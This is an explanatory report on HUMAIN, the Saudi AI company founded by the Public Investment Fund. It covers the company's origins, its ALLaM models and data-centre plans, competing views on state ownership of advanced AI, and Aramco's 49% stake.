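# HUMAIN: Saudi Arabia's State-Founded AI Company and What It Shows about State Ownership

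## How HUMAIN was founded and what it was set up to do

HUMAIN is an artificial intelligence company in Riyadh. Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, the Public Investment Fund (PIF), launched it in May 2025 and at first owned all of it. Aramco, the state-controlled oil company, has held 49% since November 2026. HUMAIN builds data centres, buys American chips for them, sells the computing capacity, and offers AI models and applications with a focus on Arabic.

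HUMAIN is worth studying mainly because of who owns it. The best-known AI developers began as private businesses, and researchers disagree over whether governments will end up owning such firms once AI becomes very powerful. Saudi Arabia founded its own AI company, largely from assets it already owned, rather than taking over a private developer.

### The fund behind the company

A sovereign wealth fund is an investment fund that a state owns. In its simplest form, the state pays in money from oil or trade surpluses, and the fund buys small holdings in many companies, mostly abroad, and collects the returns without trying to run them. PIF does some of this, and once bought about 5% of Uber. But it also founds companies inside Saudi Arabia and gives them work that the government wants done. When HUMAIN launched, PIF had founded 103 companies since 2017, according to *Saudi Arabia's PIF launches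 HUMAIN as global AI powerhouse* (OMalia, 2025), an email that a consultancy acting for PIF distributed with the fund's press release.

King Faisal created PIF in 1971, and for much of its history it mainly looked after the state's shares in listed companies. *Public Investment Fund (PIF)*, an entry in the Saudi online encyclopedia Saudipedia, lists the changes that expanded its role. In 2014 the government allowed the fund to establish companies without approval from the Council of Ministers, the Saudi cabinet. Oversight passed from the Ministry of Finance to the Council of Economic and Development Affairs in 2015, and a new law widened the fund's powers in 2019. *The Man Who Bought The World*, a critical report by Human Rights Watch, also describes how an obscure, conservatively managed fund became one of the most aggressive in the world.

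The *Public Investment Fund Law* requires PIF to seek returns for stated public purposes, including economic development and new sources of national income. It permits the fund to set up wholly owned companies. These fall under the ordinary Saudi Companies Law, but PIF's board may write specific exemptions into the articles of any company in which the fund holds more than half the capital. PIF's funding comes from its investments, borrowing, and state contributions in cash or in kind.

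Mohammed bin Salman, the crown prince and prime minister, is president of the Council of Economic and Development Affairs, to which PIF reports. By law, the council's president also chairs PIF's board. The other board members, who serve renewable five-year terms by royal order, are the fund's governor and at least four experts. The board sets investment strategy, approves budgets and loans, and makes the rules for choosing PIF's representatives on the boards of its companies. Yasir Al-Rumayyan, the governor, has the rank of minister and carries out the board's decisions.

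In April 2026 the board approved a strategy that assigns the two jobs to separate portfolios. According to PIF (2026), a Financial Portfolio now holds the investments in global markets to earn returns. A Vision Portfolio develops six parts of the Saudi economy, from tourism to clean energy, while a Strategic Portfolio manages key assets and helps PIF's companies become "global champions". The fund has more than $900 billion in assets and put over $199 billion into new Saudi projects between 2021 and 2025. AI is not one of the six areas, but a PIF deputy governor, Yazeed Al-Humied, called it an "enabler" of all six in a press release reproduced in *Saudi Aramco acquires 49% of HUMAIN with $2.6 billion cash injection* (Abdel Azim, 2026).

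HUMAIN also invests in other companies, on similar terms. "We don't do passive investments," said its chief executive, Tareq Amin (Hancock, 2026, *Saudi’s Humain turns to outside investment*). HUMAIN will invest only in firms that agree to do part of their computing in Saudi data centres or to establish a workforce in the country.

### The launch

The crown prince announced HUMAIN on 12 May 2025, with himself as chairman. The release that OMalia forwarded described a company that would "operate and invest" at every stage of the AI business, combine various data-centre projects and buy hardware. The release listed energy, healthcare, manufacturing and financial services as the industries the company would serve.

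President Trump was due in Riyadh the next day, and OMalia's covering note opened with the visit, so PIF's own publicists presented the two events together. Bloomberg's *Saudi Arabia Launches New AI Firm Ahead of Trump’s Visit* (2025) predicted that AI would feature prominently in the talks. It did, and on 13 May, during the state visit, the American chipmaker NVIDIA announced partnerships with the kingdom and with HUMAIN, as NVIDIA's *Saudi Arabia to Become a Global AI Leader With Sovereign AI Infrastructure* (2025) records.

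PIF's release named no chief executive. Amin, a Jordanian-American technologist, became HUMAIN's first chief executive that same month, according to Milken Institute's *Tareq Amin*. He came from another state-controlled business, Aramco Digital, the oil company's technology subsidiary.

The company divides its work into four lines, which HUMAIN (2025) set out in an August announcement and PIF and Aramco repeated almost word for word in November 2026. The first is data centres, meaning the buildings and their power and cooling. The second is infrastructure and cloud platforms, which covers the chips inside those buildings and the software customers use to rent them. The third is developing models, chiefly a family of Arabic language models called ALLaM. The fourth is applications, which the company calls "solutions", such as HUMAIN Chat, a conversational app, and HUMAIN OS, which lets office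 workers operate business software by typing requests in Arabic or English.

These business lines can succeed or fail separately. A foreign AI developer could rent HUMAIN's chips without using ALLaM, and a Saudi ministry could use HUMAIN applications that run on another developer's model. Evidence that HUMAIN rents out a lot of computing power therefore doesn't show that it is a strong developer of AI.

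### What the state already had

HUMAIN's most direct predecessor was the Saudi Company for Artificial Intelligence (SCAI). PIF set it up in 2021 as its arm for AI and other new technology, with projects in smart cities, energy, healthcare and finance (Arab News, *Saudi crown prince launches HUMAIN to position Kingdom as global AI hub*, 2025). PIF owned all of SCAI and later transferred it to HUMAIN, according to a release in TechAfrica News (2025). SCAI's old website now directs visitors to HUMAIN (SCAI, 2025).

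The Saudi Data and AI Authority (SDAIA), a government agency, supplied HUMAIN's models and many of the people who make them. Middle East AI News' *HUMAIN to launch a powerful new Arabic AI model suite* describes HUMAIN as a merger of SCAI with SDAIA's model-development team, joined by experts from Aramco Digital and from Tonomus, the technology company of the NEOM building project. Yaser Al-Onaizan, HUMAIN's deputy chief executive and head of models, previously led language-model work at SDAIA's National Center for AI, according to MEA Tech Watch's *Former Rakuten CEO Tareq Amin Leads Saudi AI Infrastructure Firm Humain*.

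Aramco's contribution is less clear. Its AI assets included a data centre with 19,000 chips from the American company Groq, but in October 2025 neither Aramco nor PIF disclosed which assets would be transferred to HUMAIN, according to Middle East AI News' *Aramco to merge AI assets with HUMAIN*. The November 2026 release puts Aramco's cash contribution at about $2.6 billion in 2026, but describes the rest only as "AI, compute, and digital assets" together with capabilities and talent.

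ALLaM is two years older than HUMAIN. SDAIA's centre released it as a pilot chat app in May 2023, according to Middle East AI News' *HUMAIN Chat goes live powered by ALLaM 34B LLM*. A year later, IBM (2024) announced that customers could use ALLaM on its AI platform, watsonx. *ALLaM*, a technical paper by the centre's staff (Bari, Alnumay and colleagues, 2024), describes how they built the early versions. Three of the paper's four models began as Llama-2, a model from the American company Meta that handled Arabic poorly. The team added Arabic word-pieces to its vocabulary and continued training it on a mixture of 55% English and 45% Arabic text. Arabic text was so scarce that half of the Arabic portion was machine-translated from English. The team trained the fourth model, one of the two smallest, from scratch.

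Accounts differ somewhat on the origins of ALLaM 34B, the version that HUMAIN launched in August 2025. HUMAIN's announcement described it as building on the centre's earlier models, and also as the work of more than 120 specialists "from the ground up". Middle East AI News reported that it was a new model, trained from scratch. *UI-Level Evaluation of ALLaM 34B*, a research paper that tested the model through HUMAIN Chat, attributes the whole ALLaM family to SDAIA and states that HUMAIN adopted the 34B model afterwards. The first two accounts are compatible, since a team can train a new model with its old data and methods, but the paper differs from them on who made it. HUMAIN was only three months old at the launch, so a good part of the work probably predates the company.

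HUMAIN can accurately be called state-owned "from inception", since PIF held all the shares on the first day and SCAI and the model team had already belonged to the state. But the description is misleading in most other respects. The launch reorganised existing programmes more than it began a new one, and some of what those programmes relied on, such as Llama-2 and the chips, came from private American companies.

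### Compute, models and kinds of state power

In AI, "compute" means the chips and data centres used to train and run models. In the ALLaM paper, Bari and colleagues report that they had access to between 128 and 1,024 of NVIDIA's A100 chips, and they estimate the training at 5 million chip-hours. That is about 200 days with 1,024 chips running day and night.

Chips of this sort use a great deal of electricity, so the industry measures data centres by the power they can draw. One A100 draws up to 400 watts, so 1,024 of them need about 0.4 megawatts (a megawatt is a million watts) before cooling and other equipment. Official figures cited by Hancock put the total capacity of Saudi Arabia's data centres at 467 megawatts in early 2026, up from 68 in 2021. HUMAIN's target, according to the November 2026 release from PIF and Aramco, is 3 gigawatts (3,000 megawatts) by 2030, more than six times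 that national total. Megawatts measure a site's electrical supply but don't show how many chips are in place, how good they are, or who uses them for what.

Computing power can be used to train a model or to run it. Training is the long computation that sets a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output. Running a model, also called inference, applies those parameters to users' requests and continues for as long as the model has users. A country can do a lot of one and very little of the other. In August 2025, for example, Groq offered two new models from the American developer OpenAI on servers in Dammam the day they were released, although nobody in Saudi Arabia had trained either model.

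Groq could do this because the two models are open-weight, meaning that their developer publishes the trained parameters for others to download and run. HUMAIN also offers a small open-weight model, *ALLaM-7B-Instruct-preview*, which came from SDAIA's centre. HUMAIN Chat is a closed service, where people can ask the model questions but cannot obtain it. HUMAIN also plans an open-weight model with 3 trillion parameters, which will be "available in Saudi Arabia" in December 2026, according to *HUMAIN CEO unveils December AI stack rollout, HUMAIN+ launch plans for 2027* (Alhamawi, 2026). That wording would also fit a model that another company trained.

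A frontier model is one whose general capability is at or near the best available at the time. Models don't keep the label for long. In 2024, Bari and colleagues counted Llama-3 among the frontier-class models, while most of their own models started from Llama-2.

Full state ownership means that the state, or bodies it owns, hold all of a company's shares. HUMAIN was an example at its launch, when Gulf Business' *New PIF company* (2025) described it as wholly owned by PIF. State control is the power to decide what a company does, and a government can get it without any shares, through laws, licences or appointments. The US government, for instance, uses export licences to decide which foreign buyers an American chipmaker may supply. Nationalisation is a state's takeover of a privately owned company. Aramco, for example, belonged to American oil companies until the Saudi government bought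 them out in stages, finishing in 1980. HUMAIN's founding was not a nationalisation, because no private owner gave up a company.

### Timeline

- 2021: PIF sets up SCAI.
- May 2023: SDAIA's National Center for AI releases ALLaM as a pilot chat app.
- 21 May 2024: SDAIA and IBM announce ALLaM's launch on watsonx.
- 12 May 2025: The crown prince launches HUMAIN, with PIF as its only owner.
- 13 May 2025: NVIDIA announces its partnership with HUMAIN during President Trump's visit.
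- 25 August 2025: HUMAIN launches HUMAIN Chat, which runs on ALLaM 34B.
- 28 October 2025: PIF and Aramco announce a non-binding plan for Aramco to buy a minority stake.
- September 2026: Amin says that he is assembling a team to prepare a stock-market listing.
- 1 November 2026: PIF and Aramco announce that Aramco's purchase of 49% has closed, as Asharq Al-Awsat's *Aramco Acquires 49% Stake in HUMAIN* (2026) reports.
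- December 2026: HUMAIN's date for making the 3-trillion-parameter model available in Saudi Arabia.

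## Four views of what HUMAIN shows about state ownership

Most people who write about HUMAIN focus on Saudi investment, American chips or data centres, and few ask what the company shows about who will own advanced AI. Still, their remarks, together with older research on state companies, support four different answers. State ownership may last, because a state can supply things that private owners can't. It may be a first stage that ends when outside investors come in. It may bring little independence, because the chips and the best models come from abroad. Or HUMAIN may be too far behind the leading developers to be evidence about them.

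Tareq Amin, HUMAIN's chief executive, has made statements that support each of the four views, many of them in one interview that Martin (2026) published as *The 'Switzerland' of AI*. These statements conflict less than they seem to, because a chief executive can want the state's land, outsiders' money and American chips at the same time.

### State ownership can last

A data centre needs electricity, land and permits, and the Saudi state can supply all of them. According to Fierce Network's *Humain plugs in to 'remarkable,' plentiful power for AI advantage*, Amin told a Cisco conference that he had asked the energy ministry to find power substations on government land. In under six weeks, 16 government bodies identified 211 plots with more than 14 gigawatts of capacity. That is more than four times the 3 gigawatts that HUMAIN has said it will build, but the figure counts power that data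 centres could use, not anything HUMAIN has built. Amin called the exercise "public-private partnership at its best", although PIF then owned HUMAIN outright. The exercise illustrates the main advantage of state ownership, which is that ministries have a reason to cooperate quickly when the owner is also the government.

Amin estimates that cheap power cuts the total cost of building and running AI infrastructure by 20–30%. Kahn (2025), in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang earnings call namechecked Saudi AI company Humain*, reports a similar Saudi belief that the kingdom can serve AI software for 30% less than in the United States, partly because permits and construction are easier. Both figures come from the Saudi side, which is selling these services. In Oxford Business Group's *Tareq Amin, CEO, HUMAIN*, Amin also cites regulation as an advantage, including planned "data embassies" that would let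 foreign customers keep data in the kingdom under their own country's law. He thinks Saudi Arabia can become the third major centre for AI computing, after the United States and China. Soliman (2025), in *Saudi Arabia’s AI ambition, and what it means for the United States*, reports that PIF's governor, Yasir Al-Rumayyan, also cited the country's energy supply as an advantage at HUMAIN's launch.

Amin and PIF talk mainly about energy and land, so the rest of the case is an inference from how the fund works. A state can provide patient capital, meaning money from an owner willing to wait many years for a return. PIF's law requires it to pursue economic development as well as profit, so the fund has a reason to keep a company whose benefits go partly to other Saudi businesses. The state can also be the first large customer. Alvarez & Marsal, a consultancy that Hancock cites, expects demand for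 Saudi data centres to come partly from a "cloud-first" rule for the public sector, backed by laws on where data may be kept. A new company with government contracts can borrow and build before it wins any foreign business.

None of this strictly requires the state to hold the shares. Amazon plans to spend $5.3 billion on its own cloud data centres in the kingdom, and a privately owned HUMAIN could have leased the same 211 plots. For state ownership to last, a government must also be able to run such a company competently for decades.

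The best evidence that a Gulf government can do this comes from the political scientist Steffen Hertog's *Defying the resource curse* (2010), which explains how several Gulf monarchies created profitable and well-managed state companies. These monarchies are rentier states, which live largely on income from oil, and researchers generally expect such states to have especially poor public sectors. Hertog attributes the exceptions to two conditions that held together. The monarchies had no populist history, meaning that their rulers did not build their power on mass movements to which they then owed jobs and cheap goods, and the rulers could make economic policy without bargaining with organised groups. A ruler in that position who wants a company to make money can protect it from everybody else's demands.

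Those demands can be expensive. The OECD's *State-Owned Enterprises in the Middle East and North Africa* (2013), which Hertog helped to prepare, compares two state-owned Gulf airlines. Kuwait Airways had 5,000 staff and about 10 working aircraft, or about 500 people per aircraft, while Dubai's Emirates had about 200 per aircraft.

Saudi Arabia has produced both kinds of company. *Petromin* (Hertog, 2008) is a history of the state oil agency of that name, which the government created in 1962 with the idea that it might one day replace Aramco. Petromin's governor started refineries, steel and glass works, petrochemical projects and a shipping business. Many of these ventures made no progress or ended in disputes, and many of the employees seemed underqualified. Between 1970 and 1984 Petromin's output of refined products rose only from 226,000 to 349,000 barrels a day, a negligible gain for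 the money spent. Fahd, first as crown prince and later as king, kept Aramco separate from the rest of the state, with American-style management and control over its own operating revenue. His protégés also built SABIC, a petrochemicals company that became large and very profitable. The same state was behind all three companies, so ownership can't explain why Aramco and SABIC did well while Petromin had to be dissolved.

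Hertog did not write about HUMAIN, and it isn't obvious which of these companies HUMAIN most resembles. He concluded that Saudi Arabia could not have built an organisation like Aramco from scratch, because Aramco's abilities came from its years under American owners. HUMAIN had no comparable period. SABIC is the more encouraging precedent because Saudis built it themselves, but HUMAIN's very broad mandate, from data centres to office software, slightly resembles Petromin's.

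Another question is how well HUMAIN is insulated from the palace. The crown prince chairs both PIF and HUMAIN, and according to *The Public Investment Fund and Salman's state*, a journal article on the fund's politics, PIF's governance mirrors the concentration of authority around him. In Hertog's history, attention from the palace could help or hurt state companies. The king's backing kept the bureaucracy out of Aramco, but a refinery at Rabigh that became Fahd's "pet project" suffered years of delays and overruns and helped to ruin Petromin. Amin told Martin that if "His Royal Highness" asks him to build faster, he will "absolutely accelerate". That would be an advantage if the crown prince judges demand well, but a more independent company could refuse if he judges it badly.

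### The forecast that governments will take over AGI

HUMAIN may seem to fit a forecast about the United States that Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made in his June 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. One essay, *IV. The Project*, predicts "some form of government AGI project" by 2027 or 2028. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do. Aschenbrenner expects it to lead quickly to superintelligence, AI much smarter than humans.

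He argues that if superintelligence can make existing weapons obsolete, a lead of a few months could decide a war, and he finds it absurd to think the US government would leave superintelligence to a startup. He also thinks private companies can't protect their models from a determined foreign intelligence service, because that would take vetting, constant monitoring and physical security of a kind only a government can provide. Finally, he doesn't want any chief executive to have sole command of something comparable to a nuclear arsenal. He expects the government to be slow to see all this and then to move very fast after some frightening demonstration, much as it did when Covid arrived in March 2020.

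Aschenbrenner writes that the project needn't be "literal nationalization", though it might be. He expects something closer to the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, which are private contractors. Cloud companies, AI developers and the government might form a joint venture, which the developers would join more or less voluntarily, and the companies would be free to develop civilian uses afterwards. He notes that this would leave much more in private hands than America's nuclear weapons programme does. Some readers take the essay as a firmer forecast of nationalisation than it makes. Dubach's *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* describes him as calling for the largest peacetime industrial nationalisation in American history.

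A government could direct AI development without buying shares in the companies. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) points to the Defense Production Act, an American law that allows the president to make companies accept contracts needed for national defence and to control the distribution of the materials involved. A president might use it to reserve the necessary chips for a government project, which would in effect ban anyone else from training a frontier model. The companies would keep their owners, but the result could be similar to nationalisation. A central project also has some official support. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) notes that the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, has formally recommended a "Manhattan Project" for AGI.

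So the forecast is about state control and does not specify ownership. In HUMAIN's case, state ownership came first, long before the company had any technology that a defence ministry would want to take over, and the stated purpose was economic. Even if HUMAIN became very successful, it would therefore not confirm Aschenbrenner's prediction. His case for government control also does not apply easily to Saudi Arabia, because it relies on American courts, elections and constitutional checks to restrain whoever is in charge.

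Others doubt that governments will take even this much control. *An AI Manhattan Project is not inevitable* observes that armies depend completely on electricity, steel, explosives and computers, yet governments have mostly just bought them. Nationalising such industries is costly, and states can keep their secrets and their technological lead without it. The disagreement depends on whether AGI is more like electricity, which many suppliers can sell to everyone, or the atomic bomb, where being first mattered enormously. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard*, a review of Aschenbrenner's predictions, finds growing involvement by national-security agencies but no government project. It leaves the question open because his deadline hasn't passed.

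### State ownership is a first stage

Amin is the most prominent person who expects HUMAIN to outgrow its first owner. He told Martin that his goal is "30% shareholder financing and 70% third party" and that he would love to open the company to investors from the rest of the world. HUMAIN also plans to list its shares. PIF's launch release, *HRH Crown Prince launches HUMAIN as global AI powerhouse* (2025), also describes the fund as laying foundations for local and foreign partners to invest, although that passage is about the Saudi economy in general.

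On this view, the state pays for the early years, when the risks are too large or too unfamiliar for private investors. Once the company has buildings and paying customers, the state can sell. Amin described a similar change, saying that HUMAIN's story had been "a PowerPoint" a year earlier and that investors could now see the thing itself.

PIF has its own reasons to want outside investors. Kurt Davis Jr of Alvarez & Marsal told Hancock that the listing is "a funding-discipline decision as much as a monetization one", because PIF has told its companies to take less money from the state. An idea from the Hungarian economist János Kornai helps explain why an owner might need help with discipline.

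A company ordinarily has a hard budget constraint, meaning that it must cover its spending from what it earns or can borrow on its own merits, or fail. *The Soft Budget Constraint* (Kornai, 1986) describes what happens when another institution, typically a paternalistic state, will cover the shortfall, for example through subsidies, tax exemptions or easy credit. The more managers expect a rescue, the softer the constraint and the less attention they give to prices and costs.

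Suppose, for example, that a data centre costs $100 million and has an even chance of earning $150 million or nothing. The company gains $50 million if the project succeeds and loses $100 million if it fails. That is an expected loss of $25 million, so a careful company won't build it. Now suppose the managers think there is an 80% chance that the state will cover a failure. Their expected loss from failure falls from $50 million to $10 million, while the expected gain from success is still $25 million, so the project looks $15 million better than doing nothing. If they are right, the state faces an expected bill of $40 million. The project still has an expected loss of $25 million overall, but the state would bear most of the cost of failure.

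State companies in the Middle East have received this kind of help in many forms, and the OECD report describes several that don't appear openly in any budget. PIF made large, cheap loans to public companies for strategic projects. Other state companies supplied fuel or electricity below the market price. Governments bought services from their own firms at high prices. Kuwait's government, for example, had to buy its employees' business flights from Kuwait Airways at full fare. A guaranteed first customer can therefore hide a young company's losses as well as help it get started.

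A government can suddenly have to cover the debts of a company it owns. In 2009 Dubai World, a conglomerate owned by the government of Dubai, had $59 billion of debt, and the emirate had to borrow $10 billion from its neighbour Abu Dhabi. Dubai's government had never received more than $800 million a year in dividends from all its companies combined.

HUMAIN's plans are large enough for PIF to worry about this. At the industry average that Amin gave Martin, $11–12 million per megawatt, the 3 gigawatts of data centres that HUMAIN has announced would cost $33–36 billion to build. PIF has over $900 billion in assets but can still be short of cash, because its wealth is largely in holdings that it can't sell quickly or doesn't want to sell. According to Steptoe's *Endgame 2030*, financial journalists saw PIF's April 2026 strategy as a turn from rapid growth to efficiency, and the war with Iran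 had by then put new strain on government finances across the Gulf.

Simply announcing an end to rescues may not help, because managers will doubt that the state would let a company chaired by the crown prince fail. Outside investors, who look at projects before paying for them, make the announcement somewhat more believable. Amin says lenders first ask who has agreed to buy the computing capacity and on what terms, so he tries to balance new construction against signed contracts. A stock-market listing would add audited accounts. Davis also expects it to lower HUMAIN's borrowing costs, though he warns that investors in a 2029 listing would be buying in before most of the spending had taken place.

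There are good reasons to doubt that things will go so smoothly. Guriev (2018), in *Soft budget constraints and state capitalism*, uses Kornai's idea to explain why governments often fail to privatise their worst companies. Selling one means admitting a loss, and the official who supervised it would take the blame, so it is safer for that official to keep the company going and hope it recovers. If HUMAIN did badly, PIF might therefore keep it longer, which is the opposite of what a fund in need of discipline ought to do. Kornai and Guriev were writing about state companies in general, so applying their argument to HUMAIN is an inference.

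Outside money doesn't always harden the budget constraint either. The OECD report found that private banks lent to Gulf state companies at lower rates than they offered to large, established private groups, because they expected the government to back the debt. Lenders who expect a rescue have little reason to be strict. Amin's 70% is also a share of the financing, which could include loans as well as equity, so HUMAIN could reach that goal by borrowing while the state kept every share.

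### Ownership brings little independence

Mohammed Soliman, an analyst of Gulf technology policy at the Middle East Institute in Washington, has written more directly about HUMAIN's relations with the United States than about its ownership. In a January 2026 memo for the institute, he welcomes the US decision to let HUMAIN and G42, a similar company in the United Arab Emirates, buy advanced chips if they meet US security and reporting requirements. He thinks the approvals appeal to the US government partly because they keep the Gulf "anchored to the American technology stack" as its data centres grow.

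Soliman's argument suggests that owning HUMAIN gives the Saudi state little independence, though he doesn't say so. PIF can appoint HUMAIN's directors and approve its budget, but it can't make chips, and the company must keep buying them because they wear out or become outdated. Whoever controls the chip supply therefore has a say in each new phase of construction, regardless of who owns the company. HUMAIN has already restricted its choice of suppliers to suit American preferences. Amin said in October 2025 that his guarantees to American officials included a promise never to buy equipment from the Chinese company Huawei, according to Bloomberg Government's *Saudi AI Chief Vows to Avoid Huawei Tech* (2025).

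Soliman later went further, suggesting to Hancock that G42 and HUMAIN want outside capital, and possibly majority American ownership, partly to keep their access to American technology. If he is right about HUMAIN, the Saudi state may give up some of its ownership to get chips, and it would be hard to call that ownership a source of independence.

The United States also depends on Saudi Arabia to some extent. In his 2025 article, Soliman describes the Gulf as a "swing region" between the United States and China, whose alignment with Washington "is not guaranteed". In his memo, he argues that the United States needs computing capacity overseas to stay ahead of China. That gives Saudi Arabia bargaining power, and state ownership may well increase it, because the crown prince can discuss chips, oil and investment with the US government at the same meeting, whereas a private data-centre company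 can offer only data centres.

Janet Egan, of the Center for a New American Security in Washington, worried that the Saudis would gain too much from the bargaining. She told Fortune (2025) that the United States might trade away its chip restrictions for short-term gains and lose a long-term strategic advantage. She favoured some partnerships with Gulf states but objected to giving them unrestricted access when they already had the energy and the money. Egan and Soliman disagree about how generous Washington should be, but both treat chips as the main source of American influence. That influence would shrink if the conditions became loose or easy to evade.

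Models pose a similar problem. Martin said that the United States had temporarily cut off access to some models and asked Amin what this meant for HUMAIN. Amin replied that open-weight models are his short-term strategy "to guarantee sovereignty". He said HUMAIN would be a "Switzerland for open models", with partners such as Reflection AI in the United States and Mistral in France. HUMAIN has also built a platform on a Chinese model. In the Oxford Business Group interview, Amin was more ambitious, saying that sovereignty in innovation comes from owning the architecture and the intellectual property.

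Once HUMAIN has downloaded a model's open weights, a foreign government can't switch the model off. But the developer may not release the next version, and HUMAIN still needs chips to run the model. A private Saudi company could download the same files, so whatever independence they bring doesn't come from state ownership.

### HUMAIN is too far from the frontier

Another possible view is that all of this has very little to do with AGI. Nobody prominent seems to have argued this about HUMAIN specifically, but the argument is easy to assemble from what Amin and others have said.

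Amin told Martin that nobody in the Middle East could yet claim to have built a state-of-the-art frontier model. He said training ALLaM took about 4,000 graphics chips, whereas OpenAI has hundreds of thousands. He named two big obstacles, a shortage of expert researchers and a shortage of computing power. State ownership alone solves neither problem. Kahn's 2025 article suggests that HUMAIN's biggest impact may be in building data centres and leasing them to other AI companies. For some customers, state-owned HUMAIN builds the site to order and provides the electricity, while the customer, a private company, buys the chips and presumably decides what they compute.

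The reasons people give for expecting states to take over AI developers don't apply to such a company. Aschenbrenner's argument is about who commands systems that could overturn the military balance. A state can stop customers from building a superweapon without nationalising the company that rents them computing power. A state that owns data centres to promote economic growth is doing something fairly familiar, since states already own ports and power stations that private companies use.

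If Aschenbrenner is right, HUMAIN could end up further from the frontier than it is now. He wants the data centres for AGI to be built in the United States, and Dwarkesh's interview *Leopold Aschenbrenner* lists the "dangers of outsourcing clusters to the Middle East" among its topics. His essay proposes that a close alliance of democracies develop superintelligence together. Other countries, including non-democracies, would receive a share of the peaceful benefits if they gave up their own projects. Saudi Arabia would presumably be in this second group.

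One reply is that HUMAIN may not stay behind the leading developers. Amin expects the region to catch up eventually, and the partnership with Reflection AI is meant to help his team turn ALLaM into a frontier model. Another is that computing power may be the scarce resource. Aschenbrenner expects data centres for the leading models to cost hundreds of billions of dollars, which would leave only two or three main developers. HUMAIN hopes to supply 6% of the world's AI computing power by 2034, according to Kahn. If a leading developer came to depend on its sites, the Saudi state would have some power over frontier AI without training any models.

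Because HUMAIN is behind the frontier, it can't show how a government would behave if it owned the world's most capable AI. It can still show whether a state can fund an AI company without covering all its losses, or run one without filling it with political projects. Hertog learned a good deal about state ownership from a failed refiner and an overstaffed airline.

### Where the views disagree about facts

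Several of these views could be true together. For example, HUMAIN might stay in state hands for decades and depend on American chips the whole time. But the views lead to different expectations about what the company will do, and the table lists some findings that would help decide between them.

| View | Would count for it | Would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| State ownership can last | HUMAIN covers its costs with revenue from customers outside the government, and the state keeps its shares even though private buyers want them | PIF has to rescue the company repeatedly, or officials impose staff and projects on it |
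| State ownership is a first stage | Private investors buy shares that carry votes, and lenders accept that they could lose money | New money comes mainly from other state bodies, or PIF guarantees the debts |
| Ownership brings little independence | American officials use the supply of chips to influence HUMAIN's shareholders, customers or equipment | HUMAIN refuses an important American condition and still gets enough good chips, from the United States or elsewhere |
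| HUMAIN is too far from the frontier | It mostly rents out capacity, and its best models start from other developers' work | Its own staff train a model close to the best available, or a leading developer can't easily do without its data centres |

Some findings will be ambiguous. If an American company bought a large stake in HUMAIN, for example, the sale could be the end of a first stage or a concession to keep the chips coming. If the buyer paid a good price and the export conditions didn't change, the reason was probably money. If Washington relaxed its controls soon afterwards, Soliman's explanation would be more plausible.

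The absence of private shareholders is weak evidence for now. HUMAIN is less than two years old, and Amin's target for the listing is 2029, so even someone confident that the state will sell would not expect it to have sold much yet. The terms of HUMAIN's borrowing are more informative. If the state guaranteed the debt, PIF would still carry the risk, however many outside lenders there were.

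## Does full state ownership last? Aramco's stake, outside money and the planned listing

PIF owned all of HUMAIN for almost 18 months. It now owns 51%, and Aramco owns the other 49%. The Saudi state also owns nearly all of Aramco, so most of the stake PIF gave up stayed with the state. Amin has talked about outside investors.

### From one owner to two

The change began on 28 October 2025, when PIF and Aramco signed a non-binding term sheet, a summary of a deal's main points agreed before the contracts are written. PIF (2025) announced that Aramco would acquire "a significant minority stake" while PIF kept the majority, but gave no percentage or price. The deal still needed regulatory approval.

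The deal closed a year later, on 1 November 2026. According to the joint release that Abdel Azim reproduced, Aramco holds its 49% through a wholly owned subsidiary. The two owners gave no value for the AI, compute and digital assets that Aramco is contributing alongside its $2.6 billion in cash. PIF is also contributing AI assets and staff. The Saudi business newspaper Al-Eqtisadiah (2026) reports that both owners will oversee HUMAIN's growth plans, so Aramco doesn't look like a passive investor.

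Aramco's cash for its stake in HUMAIN goes into the company, although a headline such as Arab News' *Aramco closes $2.6bn deal for 49% stake in Humain* (2026) could give the impression that Aramco paid PIF for the shares. Aramco did pay PIF in 2020, when it bought the fund's 70% stake in the petrochemicals company SABIC for $69.1 billion, according to PIF. The fund could spend that money on other things. It gets no cash from the HUMAIN deal, but it now has a partner to share the cost of building data centres.

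Aramco has commercial reasons for taking part. The joint release mentions revenue growth, "attractive margins" and a chance to earn more from AI assets that Aramco already has. Aramco also expects to use HUMAIN's infrastructure in its industrial operations, which would make it a customer as well as an owner. If it paid more than the market price for that computing, the excess would be an unrecorded subsidy to HUMAIN. There is no sign of this so far, but the possibility makes sales to Aramco weak evidence of commercial success.

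### Who owns HUMAIN, counting through Aramco

An owner's look-through stake in a company includes what it holds through other companies. In HUMAIN's case, it depends on who owns Aramco. Invezz's *Saudi Aramco's profit falls 12% in 2025, announces $3B buyback* (2026) reports that in March 2026 the Saudi state directly held nearly 81.5% of Aramco and PIF held another 16%. That leaves about 2.5% for everyone else. Multiplying each share by 49% gives that owner's stake in HUMAIN through Aramco.

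| Owner | Direct stake in HUMAIN | Stake through Aramco | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIF | 51% | 49% × 16% = 7.8% | 58.8% |
| Saudi government | None | 49% × 81.5% = 39.9% | 39.9% |
| Private investors | None | 49% × 2.5% = 1.2% | 1.2% |

The state's total is about 98.8%. (The figures in the last column add up to slightly less than 100% because of rounding.) The private share may be slightly below 1.2%, since state pension funds and similar bodies can also buy Aramco's shares on the stock exchange.

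Aramco's private shareholders include the American fund managers BlackRock and Vanguard, which raised their holdings to record levels in the first half of 2026, according to Arab News' *BlackRock, Vanguard boost Saudi Aramco stakes as earnings recover* (2026). They were buying shares in an oil company, and HUMAIN is a tiny part of it. Aramco's page on the Saudi Exchange website, *Saudi Arabian Oil Co*, put the company's market value at 6.7 trillion riyals, or about $1.8 trillion, in April 2026. At that value, someone with $1,000 of Aramco shares indirectly owns about $1.50 of HUMAIN and has no vote there.

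Full state ownership of HUMAIN, in the strict sense that the state holds every share, ended in November 2026. For most purposes, the 1.2% that private investors hold through Aramco is a technicality. The state could increase that share by selling more of Aramco, without changing HUMAIN's own list of shareholders, but private investors would need 51% of Aramco to hold even a quarter of HUMAIN this way.

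### What the deal implies about HUMAIN's value

If $2.6 billion in cash buys 49% of HUMAIN, the whole company is worth 2.6 ÷ 0.49, or about $5.3 billion, including the new cash. Without that cash, everything HUMAIN had before the deal, plus whatever PIF added, is worth about $2.7 billion, which is little for a company that plans to build more than $30 billion worth of data centres.

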